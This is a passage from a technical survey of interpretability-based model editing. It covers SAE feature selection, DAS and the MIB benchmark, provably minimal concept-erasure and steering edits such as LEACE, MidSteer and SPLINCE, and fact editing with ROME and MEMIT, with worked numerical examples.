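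Newer work with other selection scores has also found a gap between when a feature fires and what it controls. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) took the features with the largest discovery coefficients and nudged each one up and down. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effects. In 21 to 50% of cases, depending on the setting, they also had the opposite sign, so an editor relying on the sign would have pushed the model the wrong way. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes the labels in such cases as naming "an activation regime rather than a causal axis".

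### Choosing the layer and token

Each activation belongs to one token at one layer. The editor rarely knows in advance which layer and token position to edit, so the usual solution is to sweep over both. For each combination, the editor uses training data to find a candidate feature and validation data to measure the effect of editing it. They keep the combination that works best and measure the edit's effect again on test data not used to choose it.

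The last step matters because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose 30 sites all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the editor measures each on 50 examples. The standard error is about 7 points, so if the errors are independent, the best site will score about 74%. Huang and colleagues tried every layer and reported the best score on the test data itself, so their absolute figures are probably a little high, though every method had the same advantage.

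The sweep across layers should also test the whole specification, including what the edit should leave unchanged. In Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues' country feature changed the country fairly reliably from layer 8 onwards, but the share of other attributes it preserved rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16. An editor who checked only whether the country changed could have chosen too early a layer.

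Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, using instructions such as to say yes only if an item costs between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. They searched seven layers and every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. As controls, they also tested the token just before the price, when the model has not yet seen it, and a random rotation in place of the learned one. Two hypotheses, one that the model checks the price against the lower bound and the other that it checks against both bounds, reached an IIA at or above the model's own task accuracy of 85%, compared with about 50% for a random rotation. Another hypothesis, that the model measures the price's distance from the midpoint of the range, peaked at around 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation.

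Running DAS at every site takes a lot of compute. *PLOT* (2026) first narrows down the likely sites using optimal transport, a method of matching two sets of items with the least total mismatch. This step doesn't need gradients, and DAS then has to search only the remaining sites.

### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared these approaches in the causal variable track of MIB. The track covers five tasks:

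- For simple multiple-choice questions about colours and for science questions from the ARC dataset, the variables are the position of the correct option and its letter.
- For two-digit addition, the variable is whether to carry the one.
- For RAVEL, the variables are a city's country, continent and language.
- For sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple, they are the position and identity of the repeated name.

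The researchers tested Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, each on the tasks it could do. They tried every layer and a few token positions, and took the best position at each layer. For neurons, principal components and SAE features, they trained a mask to choose which units to swap, using the causal model's outputs. The table shows the IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

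| Method | Option position (colours) | Option letter (colours) | Option position (ARC) | Carry | City's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Mask over SAE features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
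| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

DAS had the best layer average for every variable and model except the carry in Gemma-2, where no method did much better than chance. SAE features never beat raw neurons on the layer average, and at their best layers they led in only a few cases, by one point. DAS had an advantage because it is trained to maximise the quantity that the benchmark scores. Mueller and colleagues treat it as a ceiling for judging unsupervised methods.

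Some of these scores overstate how well the methods work. Replacing the whole activation gets the option letter right 100% of the time at the best layer, because the activation there already contains the answer. On RAVEL, an edit that does nothing would again score about 50. SAE features average 50 for the country, and even DAS averages only 58. For the other tasks, Muratore and Mathis measured a baseline by swapping random subspaces, which scored 33 for option position and 26 for the carry. They also found that published versions of MIB report different addition scores. The addition scores here match the latest version, which they could reproduce from the released code.

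### Later results

Only one team entered the variable track of a 2025 competition based on MIB. The team extended DAS with non-linear functions during training, which raised the layer average for the country variable from 58 to 70 on RAVEL with Llama-3.1. For the carry variable, the team's simpler variant scored 53, compared with 54 for DAS. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, warn that a flexible enough non-linear map can locate features that are not in the model, so further checks are needed to show that the gain reflects better localisation.

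Muratore and Mathis's method equalled or beat the published best-layer scores of DAS in most of the multiple-choice and addition comparisons. The lead disappeared when they gave DAS the same data and training time, which suggests that the published scores understate how well DAS can perform.

Evidence on dictionaries is more mixed. *PLOT* repeated the comparison on the colour questions and again found that SAE features scored lower than principal components, at 0.756 against 0.857. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tested a different kind of dictionary, which divides activation space into regions and gives each its own local directions. With the same sort of trained mask, this dictionary beat SAEs and principal components by 3 to 16 points on RAVEL, and beat the mask over neurons in five of six cases. Those scores come from the validation split, but they suggest that the weak results in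 MIB are partly due to the standard SAE and not to unsupervised dictionaries in general.

SAEs do better when the goal is to suppress one concept while preserving others, which is easier to specify than changing a variable to a particular new value. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) first measured how distinctly each unit's activations differ between concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a dataset with 14 topics, Gemma-2 2B's neurons averaged 0.41 and the features of a large SAE averaged 0.68. They then tested suppression. When they reduced a unit's activation only in proportion to how typical it was of the target concept, SAE features gave more precise suppression than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the units to zero, SAE features were more precise in only 19 of 40, so the advantage depended on how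 the units were edited.

### Supervised search or a dictionary

DAS can test only the variable that the editor proposes, and a perfect score doesn't show that this variable is the best description of what the network stores. Geiger and colleagues found such a case in BERT, an early language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "dog" implying "animal", with an IIA of 100%. But the researchers could split the subspace almost perfectly into one part for the identity of each word, so the network was storing the two words there rather than their relation. The same split failed on the network that judged equality, so that network did store the relation.

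A dictionary can find features that nobody thought to look for, which helps when an editor suspects a bias but does not know its cause. But it is trained to reconstruct activations, not to change outputs, so there is no guarantee that any of its features controls the behaviour. The editor also needs labels or intervention tests to choose among the features, as the trained masks in MIB show. A dictionary is therefore most useful for suggesting candidates, and DAS for locating a variable the editor can already define.

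The subspace that DAS finds for a variable may not be the best one for controlling it. Muratore and Mathis trained a controller to set the option position in Gemma-2 2B to any requested value, without a source input. The controller succeeded on 81.7% of requests in a subspace that DAS had already found, 83.9% in a subspace of principal components, which need no labels to compute, and 34.2% in a random subspace. Training the subspace and the controller together raised the success rate to 94.8%, so when the goal is to set values directly, it is better to include that goal in the search for the subspace.

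## Computing an activation edit that comes with a proof

After finding the direction that carries a concept, an editor still has to decide how far to move the activation and what to do with the other directions. For a few kinds of edit, researchers have proved that one formula is the best choice. Most of these proofs show that the formula makes the smallest change that meets a stated condition on the edited activations. They don't cover behaviour outside that condition.

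### Erasing a concept

Suppose we want to remove gender from an activation $h$ so that nothing downstream can use it. Nobody can check every way of reading the activation, so the best-known proof covers only linear ones. Activations linearly guard a label $z$ if, for every convex loss, no predictor of the form $w^\top h + b$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared error and the loss used in logistic regression.

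*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that this property is equivalent to each of two simpler ones: the average activation is the same for every class, and every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label. With a convex loss, replacing each prediction by the average prediction for its class never raises the expected loss. A linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction at the average activation, so if all classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor does better than the best constant. If the averages differ, a linear predictor can achieve a lower logistic loss than any constant by putting a little weight on the difference.

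Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the activations, and let $\sigma$ be their covariance with $z$. An edit that multiplies the activation by a matrix $P$ and adds a constant guards $z$ exactly when $P\sigma = 0$. Many matrices satisfy this, including the zero matrix, which destroys everything. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one with the smallest expected squared change. For a single label and an invertible $\Sigma$, it is

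$$r(h) = h - \sigma\,k(h), \qquad k(h) = \frac{\sigma^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\sigma^\top \Sigma^{-1}\sigma}.$$

The number $k(h)$ measures the concept in the activation $h$, and the edit subtracts $k(h)\sigma$ from $h$. A label with more than two classes usually requires removing several directions at once.

Take an activation with two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both with mean zero, and let

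$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only $x_1$ is correlated with the concept, so the obvious edit is to set it to zero. The expected squared change is then the variance of $x_1$, which is 2. LEACE does the following instead:

1. Multiplying $\sigma$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives (2/3, −1/3).
2. The denominator of $k(h)$ is the first entry of that vector, 2/3.
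3. The reading is therefore $k(h) = x_1 - 0.5x_2$.
4. Subtracting $k(h)$ from the first coordinate leaves $(0.5x_2,\; x_2)$.

LEACE replaces $x_1$ with $0.5x_2$, an expected squared change of $2 - 1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. The new first coordinate is uncorrelated with the concept because $x_2$ is.

The example also shows why no other linear edit changes the activations less. Each coordinate of the edited activation must be a weighted sum of the old coordinates that is uncorrelated with $z$. Here only multiples of $x_2$ qualify. Ordinary regression gives the multiple that best approximates $x_1$, and its coefficient is the covariance of the two coordinates divided by the variance of $x_2$, which is 0.5. In general, LEACE replaces every coordinate with its best approximation among such sums, so the same edit is optimal however we weight the coordinates when measuring the change.

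An editor who knows each input's label can remove the covariance with an even smaller edit. If $z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, subtracting $z$ from $x_1$ removes the covariance and changes $x_1$ by 1 in magnitude. This is seldom possible while a model is running, because nobody has labelled the text it is processing.

### Switching one concept for another

Erasure is the wrong goal for some edits. A model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text might write more of the toxic kind, as Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, point out. They looked for the smallest change that gives activations from a source group, such as toxic text, the same average as those from a target group. The answer is to add the difference between the two averages:

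$$r(h) = h + \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}}.$$

This is the ordinary difference-of-means steering vector, used at a strength of 1. The expected squared change is the squared length of the average change plus the variance around that average. The condition fixes the first term, and a constant shift makes the second zero.

The proof assumes that the editor adds the vector only to the source group's activations. Adding it to every activation moves both groups equally and leaves them as far apart as before. To get the guarantee, the editor therefore needs a way to recognise which inputs belong to the source group.

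Singh and colleagues also derived a second edit, called MiMiC, which matches the covariances of the groups as well as their averages. With a single coordinate, it multiplies each activation's distance from the source average by the ratio of the standard deviations. Suppose the source group has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the target group has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. An activation of −0.5 is half a unit above its group's average, so MiMiC moves it to 2, one unit above the target average. The plain shift would move it to 1.5. In many dimensions the multiplier becomes the matrix

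$$\Sigma_s^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2},$$

where $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the covariances of the two groups, both of which must be invertible. If both groups have normal distributions, the steered group ends up with the same distribution as the target, so even a nonlinear reader of that layer could not tell them apart. For other distributions, only the averages and covariances are sure to match. Singh and colleagues reported that their edits reduced gender bias in classifying professions, dialect bias in classifying sentiment, and toxicity in generated text.

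Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, removed the need to recognise the source group by looking for one formula to apply to every input. For a single pair of concepts, their results amount to replacing the zero covariance that LEACE aims for with a chosen covariance $t$:

$$r(h) = h + (t - \sigma)\,k(h).$$

The reading $k(h)$ always has a covariance of 1 with the source label, so the edited activation has covariance $\sigma + (t - \sigma) = t$. Setting $t = 0$ gives LEACE. Setting $t = -\sigma$ gives a two-way swap called LEACE-Switch. MidSteer sets $t$ to the activation's covariance with the target label, so the source concept takes on the linear signature that the target concept had. Each edit is the smallest that achieves its covariance. In the two-coordinate example, with a target covariance of (0, 1), they work out as follows:

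| Edit | Covariance $t$ | Edited activation | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (0, 0) | $(0.5x_2,\; x_2)$ | 1.5 |
| LEACE-Switch | (−1, 0) | $(x_2 - x_1,\; x_2)$ | 6 |
| MidSteer | (0, 1) | $(0.5x_2,\; x_1 + 0.5x_2)$ | 3 |

Many editing methods erase a concept by deleting the activation's component along the difference of means. Gaintseva and colleagues also show that this is the same as LEACE when the activations have mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Activations rarely meet these conditions, so this deletion generally changes more than it needs to.

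The clearest test edited SDXL, an image generator, to turn horses into motorcycles. All the methods did this about equally well, but they differed on prompts that already asked for a motorcycle. An automatic score for how well the images matched "motorcycle" was 70.7 without an edit. It fell to 53.3 under LEACE-Switch, which turned motorcycles into horses, and stayed at 70.7 under MidSteer.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that last result, because its condition concerns only the source label. The edit moves an input in proportion to its reading $k(h)$, which may be far from zero for inputs containing the target concept. In the table's example, MidSteer would change the covariance with the target label from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), which is halfway towards the source. Anyone who needs the target concept to stay unchanged has to check that separately.

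Gaintseva and colleagues switched toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, MidSteer reduced the average toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, compared with 0.346 for LEACE-Switch, and neither made the answers noticeably less helpful. Plain steering left toxicity at 0.380 and damaged the model's handling of unrelated concepts. These results come from multiplying each edit by 5 and applying it at every attention layer. The proof covers only a single layer and a strength of 1, so it does not guarantee MidSteer's result here.

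### Moving one concept without moving others

The covariance conditions involve only the concepts being edited. In a different line of work, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies which direction changes one concept and leaves other concepts exactly as they were. It does this for the last step of the computation, where the model turns its final activation $h$ into word probabilities. The model stores a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$ and gives the word a probability proportional to $\exp(h^\top \gamma(y))$, so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are $h^\top(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}))$.

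Two concepts are causally separable if each can take any of its values whatever the value of the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The choice between English and French is not separable from the choice between English and Russian, because a word can't be both French and Russian.

Suppose the word vectors differ by a multiple of $\gamma_G$ whenever the gender changes and by a multiple of $\gamma_L$ whenever the language changes. Park and colleagues prove that adding a vector $v$ to the activation makes the feminine word in each pair more likely, without changing the odds of "roi" against "king", if

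$$v^\top \gamma_G > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v^\top \gamma_L = 0.$$

The vector $\gamma_G$ itself often fails this test. For example, suppose $\gamma_G = (1, 0)$ and $\gamma_L = (1, 1)$. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds of both the feminine word and the French word by 1. Adding (1, −1) also raises the log-odds of the feminine word by 1, but leaves those of the French word unchanged.

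Finding $v$ this way requires knowing every concept that should stay fixed. Park and colleagues avoid this by measuring angles with a different inner product, the causal inner product, under which separable concepts are perpendicular by definition. It has the form $\langle u, w \rangle = u^\top M w$, and the right steering vector for gender is then $M\gamma_G$. They assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, so knowing that a word is French doesn't help much in predicting its gender. They then estimate $M$ as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. LEACE also uses an inverse covariance, $\Sigma^{-1}$, but computes it from the activations on a set of inputs instead of the vocabulary.

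We need a special measure of angle because training doesn't determine ordinary angles. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every final activation by the inverse transpose of $A$, all the probabilities stay the same, but two concept directions that were perpendicular may no longer be. Ordinary angles are still sometimes informative because gradient descent tends to make independent concepts nearly perpendicular, even though the training objective doesn't require it (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*).

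The guarantee applies to the final activation and the choice of the next word. An edit at an earlier layer passes through further computation that the theorem doesn't describe. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the method also handles only two-valued concepts that appear in pairs of single tokens. It is also unclear whether the estimated geometry is real. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work and its sequel on categories and hierarchies, reports that the orthogonality found for such concepts appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't, so perpendicular directions are weak evidence that an edit will be selective.

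### Reducing the overlap between features

Dictionaries from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise the same problem with thousands of features. Let each feature $j$ have a vector $f_j$ of length 1, and suppose the model computes a feature's strength as the dot product of the activation and the feature's vector. Adding $\delta f_j$ to the activation changes the strength of feature $j$ by $\delta$, as intended, but also changes the strength of every other feature $k$ by $\delta f_k^\top f_j$. If 100 other features each have a dot product of 0.1 with $f_j$, each of their strengths changes by $0.1\,\delta$, and the squares of these changes add up to $100 \times 0.01\,\delta^2 = \delta^2$, the square of the intended change.

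Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, turned this into a bound on the model's output. They compare the word probabilities after an ideal edit, which changes one feature alone, with those after the real edit. Averaged over all $d$ features, the expected squared difference is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A\rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert (D^\top D - I)Z\rVert^2 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A\rVert^2\,\delta^2\,(d-1)\,\bar\mu.$$

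Here $D$ is the matrix of feature vectors, $Z$ holds the true feature strengths, $\lVert A\rVert$ measures how sensitive the output is to the features, and $\bar\mu$ is the average squared overlap between two different features. The first term is the error before any edit, and the second is the error the edit adds. The theorem assumes that the activation is an exact sum of dictionary features and that the output depends linearly on those features, apart from the final conversion to probabilities.

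The bound is smaller when features overlap less, but it can't become small for a large dictionary. A dictionary with more features than dimensions must have some overlap. For $d$ features in $m$ dimensions, the Welch bound implies that $(d-1)\bar\mu$ is at least $d/m - 1$. Miller and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 features with Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, so this quantity is at least 27. The squared distance between two probability distributions is never more than 2. Unless the output is very insensitive to the features, the theorem therefore permits almost any amount of interference for a strong edit.

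The practical test is more encouraging. Miller and colleagues placed the SAE after layer 13 of the model's 26, trained it on mathematics problems with a penalty on overlapping features, and then adapted the rest of the model to it. They found 12 features for male first names and took 30 word problems about men. Whenever one name's feature became active, they switched it off and inserted another's, giving 3,960 combinations of problem and names.

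The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty, and arithmetic accuracy was about the same. In one case, replacing "Mike" with a feature for aquariums produced a correct solution about Aquaman.

The improvement was mostly in efficacy. The share of the original answer preserved after the edit rose only from 0.763 to 0.773, and it was lower at the two milder penalties (0.746 and 0.730) than with no penalty. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that unchanged arithmetic is a fairly easy test of isolation, because a person's name has no bearing on the sum. The method also makes a model easier to edit by retraining it, so it can't be used to edit an existing model as it stands.

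### Readers, layers and inputs outside the proof

A nonlinear classifier may still recover a concept that is linearly guarded. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability when the concept is present, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) with equal probability when it is absent. The average activation is zero in both cases, so the concept is linearly guarded. But the product of the two coordinates is always 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent.

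In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this matters in practice when they applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four image models. They measured how well an erased attribute could be recovered using AUROC, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to compute the edit, but a small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903 on new images. The theorem applies to language models in the same way as to these image models.

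Even a linear classifier can sometimes do better than chance after the edit, because the proof covers only convex losses and accuracy isn't one. Suppose one group always scores 0, while the other scores 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but if they are the same size, a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 87.5% of cases correctly.

The proof also assumes that the editor knows the true averages and covariances. In practice, the editor estimates them from a sample, and the guarantee is exact only for that sample. On new photographs, the linear probes of He and colleagues scored between 0.538 and 0.554, so a small amount of the erased information was still detectable. A different kind of input could have different averages, and then the edit may erase the wrong direction.

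Later layers may restore the erased concept. The next feed-forward block is nonlinear, so it may turn a nonlinear trace of the concept, like the product above, back into a linear one. Attention can also copy the concept from unedited tokens. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase the concept at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They compute and apply the edit for the first layer, run the edited activations through to the second layer, compute a new edit there, and so on. Computing all the edits from the unedited model could fail, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

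They used scrubbing to measure how far language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The table shows how badly LLaMA 7B predicted text afterwards, in bits per byte:

| Intervention at every layer | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Erasing random directions | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 1.73 |
| SAL, an orthogonal projection | 3.24 |
| Guessing from word frequency alone | 2.90 |

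LEACE and SAL both guarantee that no linear predictor can recover the part of speech, so their results differ because of what else they damaged. Someone using SAL alone would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. However, LEACE can lengthen some activations, and in early experiments they grew from layer to layer until certain models produced no valid output. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection wherever LEACE alone would have increased the total variance. The blend still erases the concept, because both edits do, but it is no longer the smallest edit that does so.

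### When the concept is tied to something worth keeping

Concepts are often correlated with information the model needs, as gender is with profession in biographies. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the final layer of BERT, the accuracy of an existing classifier for professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it classified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. Retraining had given the classifier another way to treat men and women differently, even though no linear predictor could identify gender from those activations.

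Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, address the damage to the task. Their method, SPLINCE, adds a second condition to LEACE. If $\sigma_y$ is the activation's covariance with the task label, the edit must satisfy

$$P\sigma = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad P\sigma_y = \sigma_y,$$

and among the matrices that do, SPLINCE is the one with the smallest expected squared change. Return to the example with $\sigma = (1, 0)$ and suppose that $\sigma_y = (1, 1)$. LEACE changes the covariance with the task to (0.5, 1). SPLINCE replaces $x_1$ with $x_2$, which keeps it at (1, 1) and raises the cost from 1.5 to 2.

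The distortion can be much larger when the concept and the task point in nearly the same direction. If $\sigma_y = (1, 0.1)$, the only solution replaces $x_1$ with $10x_2$, which gives a distortion of 182. If the two directions are exactly parallel, there is no solution. Holsteg and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, and they list large distortions of this kind among its limitations.

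The SPLINCE paper also proves that SPLINCE has no advantage over LEACE in one common setting. If someone retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations without a penalty on its weights, the two methods lead to identical predictions, because both remove the same information and the classifier can undo any other difference. SPLINCE can help when the component that reads the activations stays fixed, as when someone edits a language model while it runs.

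Holsteg and colleagues tested that case on the final layer of Llama models with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". They wanted to remove stereotypes about plumbers and nurses while keeping factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score or factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means no effect.

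| Model | Edit | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both edits removed the stereotype and slightly overshot. SPLINCE kept more of the factual signal than LEACE, but compared with the unedited models, it strengthened that signal in one model and weakened it in the other, so preserving the covariance with a label evidently doesn't preserve the model's use of that label.

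He and colleagues proved that the difficulty lies in the goal of erasure itself. Let $y$ be a yes-or-no task label, and suppose an edit hides $z$ completely from linear readers among inputs with the same $y$. The average activation then depends only on $y$, and we can call its two values $m_1$ and $m_0$. Comparing all inputs with $z = 1$ to all inputs with $z = 0$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid z = 0] = \beta\,(m_1 - m_0),$$

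where $\beta$ is the difference between the two groups in how common $y = 1$ is. Linear guardedness over the whole population requires the left side to be zero. So either the task and the concept are unrelated ($\beta = 0$) or the activation has lost its linear information about the task ($m_1 = m_0$). An edit that keeps this information and guards $z$ overall must leave some trace of $z$ among inputs with the same task label. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage. The proof applies to SPLINCE too, since SPLINCE is designed to keep the task information.

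Their main example uses 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. A collapsed lung was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. They proposed TC-LEACE as an alternative to LEACE. It removes the covariance with the tube separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. This allows the tube to remain predictable to the extent that the diagnosis predicts it. All figures in the table are AUROC on held-out patients.

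| Measure | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube within a diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a tube within a diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE damaged linear detection of collapsed lungs much more than TC-LEACE did, and it hid the tube no better from an attacker who knew the diagnosis. Most of the damage came from comparisons between patients with both a tube and a collapsed lung and patients with neither. LEACE had to remove the part of the difference between these groups that came from the diagnosis, which made treated collapsed lungs harder to detect than untreated ones. Neither edit stopped nonlinear attackers, which the proofs don't cover.

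TC-LEACE is worth using over LEACE mainly when the task and the concept are strongly related. Over all 85 pairs of face attributes, most of them weakly related, its advantage in preserving the task was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the third of pairs with the strongest relation, it removed about two-thirds of the loss that LEACE caused in comparisons between people who differed on the hidden attribute. TC-LEACE also needs enough examples of every combination of task and concept. Only about 100 of the X-rays available for computing each edit showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and among X-rays without a collapsed lung, a linear attacker did better against TC-LEACE than against LEACE (0.651 compared with 0.608).

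## Writing an edit into the weights

Some changes have to last no matter who runs the model. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) consider steering unsuitable for removing private data because the operator has to reapply the steering on every run.

A weight edit is permanent, and the same weights process every other input, so the edit should change one fact and affect almost nothing else. In the most common approach, locate-then-edit, the editor looks for the part of the model that retrieves the fact, works out what that part should output instead, and changes the weights to produce that output.

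### Locating a fact

Locate-then-edit splits a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lionel Messi", "plays for" and "FC Barcelona". It assumes that the model retrieves facts from its feed-forward blocks. The first half of each block turns the activation into a long vector $k$, the key. A matrix $W$ then turns the key into the value $v = Wk$, which the block adds to the residual stream. If the key at the last token of "Lionel Messi" identifies the player, and the value encodes facts about him, an editor can change the fact by changing $W$ so that it maps that key to a different value.

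To find the right block, editors use causal tracing, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the model on the prompt, record its activations, and note the probability of the correct answer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually destroys the answer.
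3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the activation at one token and layer to its value from the clean run.

The effect of that activation is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If the noise lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.10 and the restoration raises it to 0.45, the effect is 50%. The restoration is an interchange intervention with the noisy run as the base and the clean run as the source.

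Tracing usually finds a large effect in two places. One is the last token of the subject in the early to middle layers, where most of the effect comes from the feed-forward blocks. The other is the end of the prompt in the upper layers, where the model produces its prediction. Editing methods target the first. Tracing can't locate a single feed-forward block very precisely, because one block contributes so little that researchers restore about ten neighbouring layers at once.

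### Computing the new weights

The editor next computes a target value $v^* = v + \delta$. With the weights frozen, gradient descent adjusts $\delta$ until adding it to the block's output makes the model give the new object. To make the result hold in different contexts, the editor averages over copies of the prompt with random text in front. A penalty discourages changes to other predictions about the subject.

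The last step is to find a change $\Delta$ to the matrix $W$ that produces the target without the help of $\delta$. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of the facts to edit, and let the columns of $V_1$ be their target values. Let $K_0$ hold the keys of a large sample of other inputs, whose current values are $V_0 = WK_0$. The editor minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\rVert^2.$$

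The first term is the error on the new facts. The second equals $\lVert \Delta K_0\rVert^2$, the disturbance to everything in the sample. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\left(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1,$$

where $R$ is the amount by which the current values miss their targets. Nobody has a list of everything a model knows, so editors estimate $K_0K_0^\top$ from text, typically using 100,000 facts from Wikipedia.

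Suppose that keys have two coordinates, the value is a single number, and the value for the key $k = (1, 1)$ should rise by 1. Suppose also that the other inputs use the first coordinate much more than the second:

$$K_0K_0^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The table compares three possible updates.

| Update | $\Delta$ | Change for the edited key | Disturbance $\lVert \Delta K_0\rVert^2$ |
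|---|---|---|---|
| Along the key itself | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Smallest disturbance that hits the target exactly | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Least squares, as in the formula above | (0.05, 0.47) | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Both of the better updates rely on the second coordinate because few other inputs use it. Least squares gets only about halfway to the target because it gives the new fact the same weight as the old ones. In practice, a tuning constant sets this balance.

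### ROME and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues' first method, ROME (2022), writes one fact into one layer and hits the target exactly. With $C = K_0K_0^\top$, its update is

$$\Delta = (v^* - Wk)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}.$$

Their next method, MEMIT, uses the least-squares formula to write thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It edits the earliest layer first, giving it an equal share of the change still needed. It then recomputes the keys, since editing one layer alters the inputs to the next, and repeats the process for each later layer.

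A single ROME edit can ruin a model if the denominator in its update formula is very small, because the update then becomes enormous. Earlier work had found this problem when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, confirmed it with a new example in GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model. After they edited the model to place China in Antarctica, its perplexity rose fiftyfold, meaning it became much worse at predicting ordinary text. An edit placing Sri Lanka south of Australia did no such damage, and its subject has more than one token.

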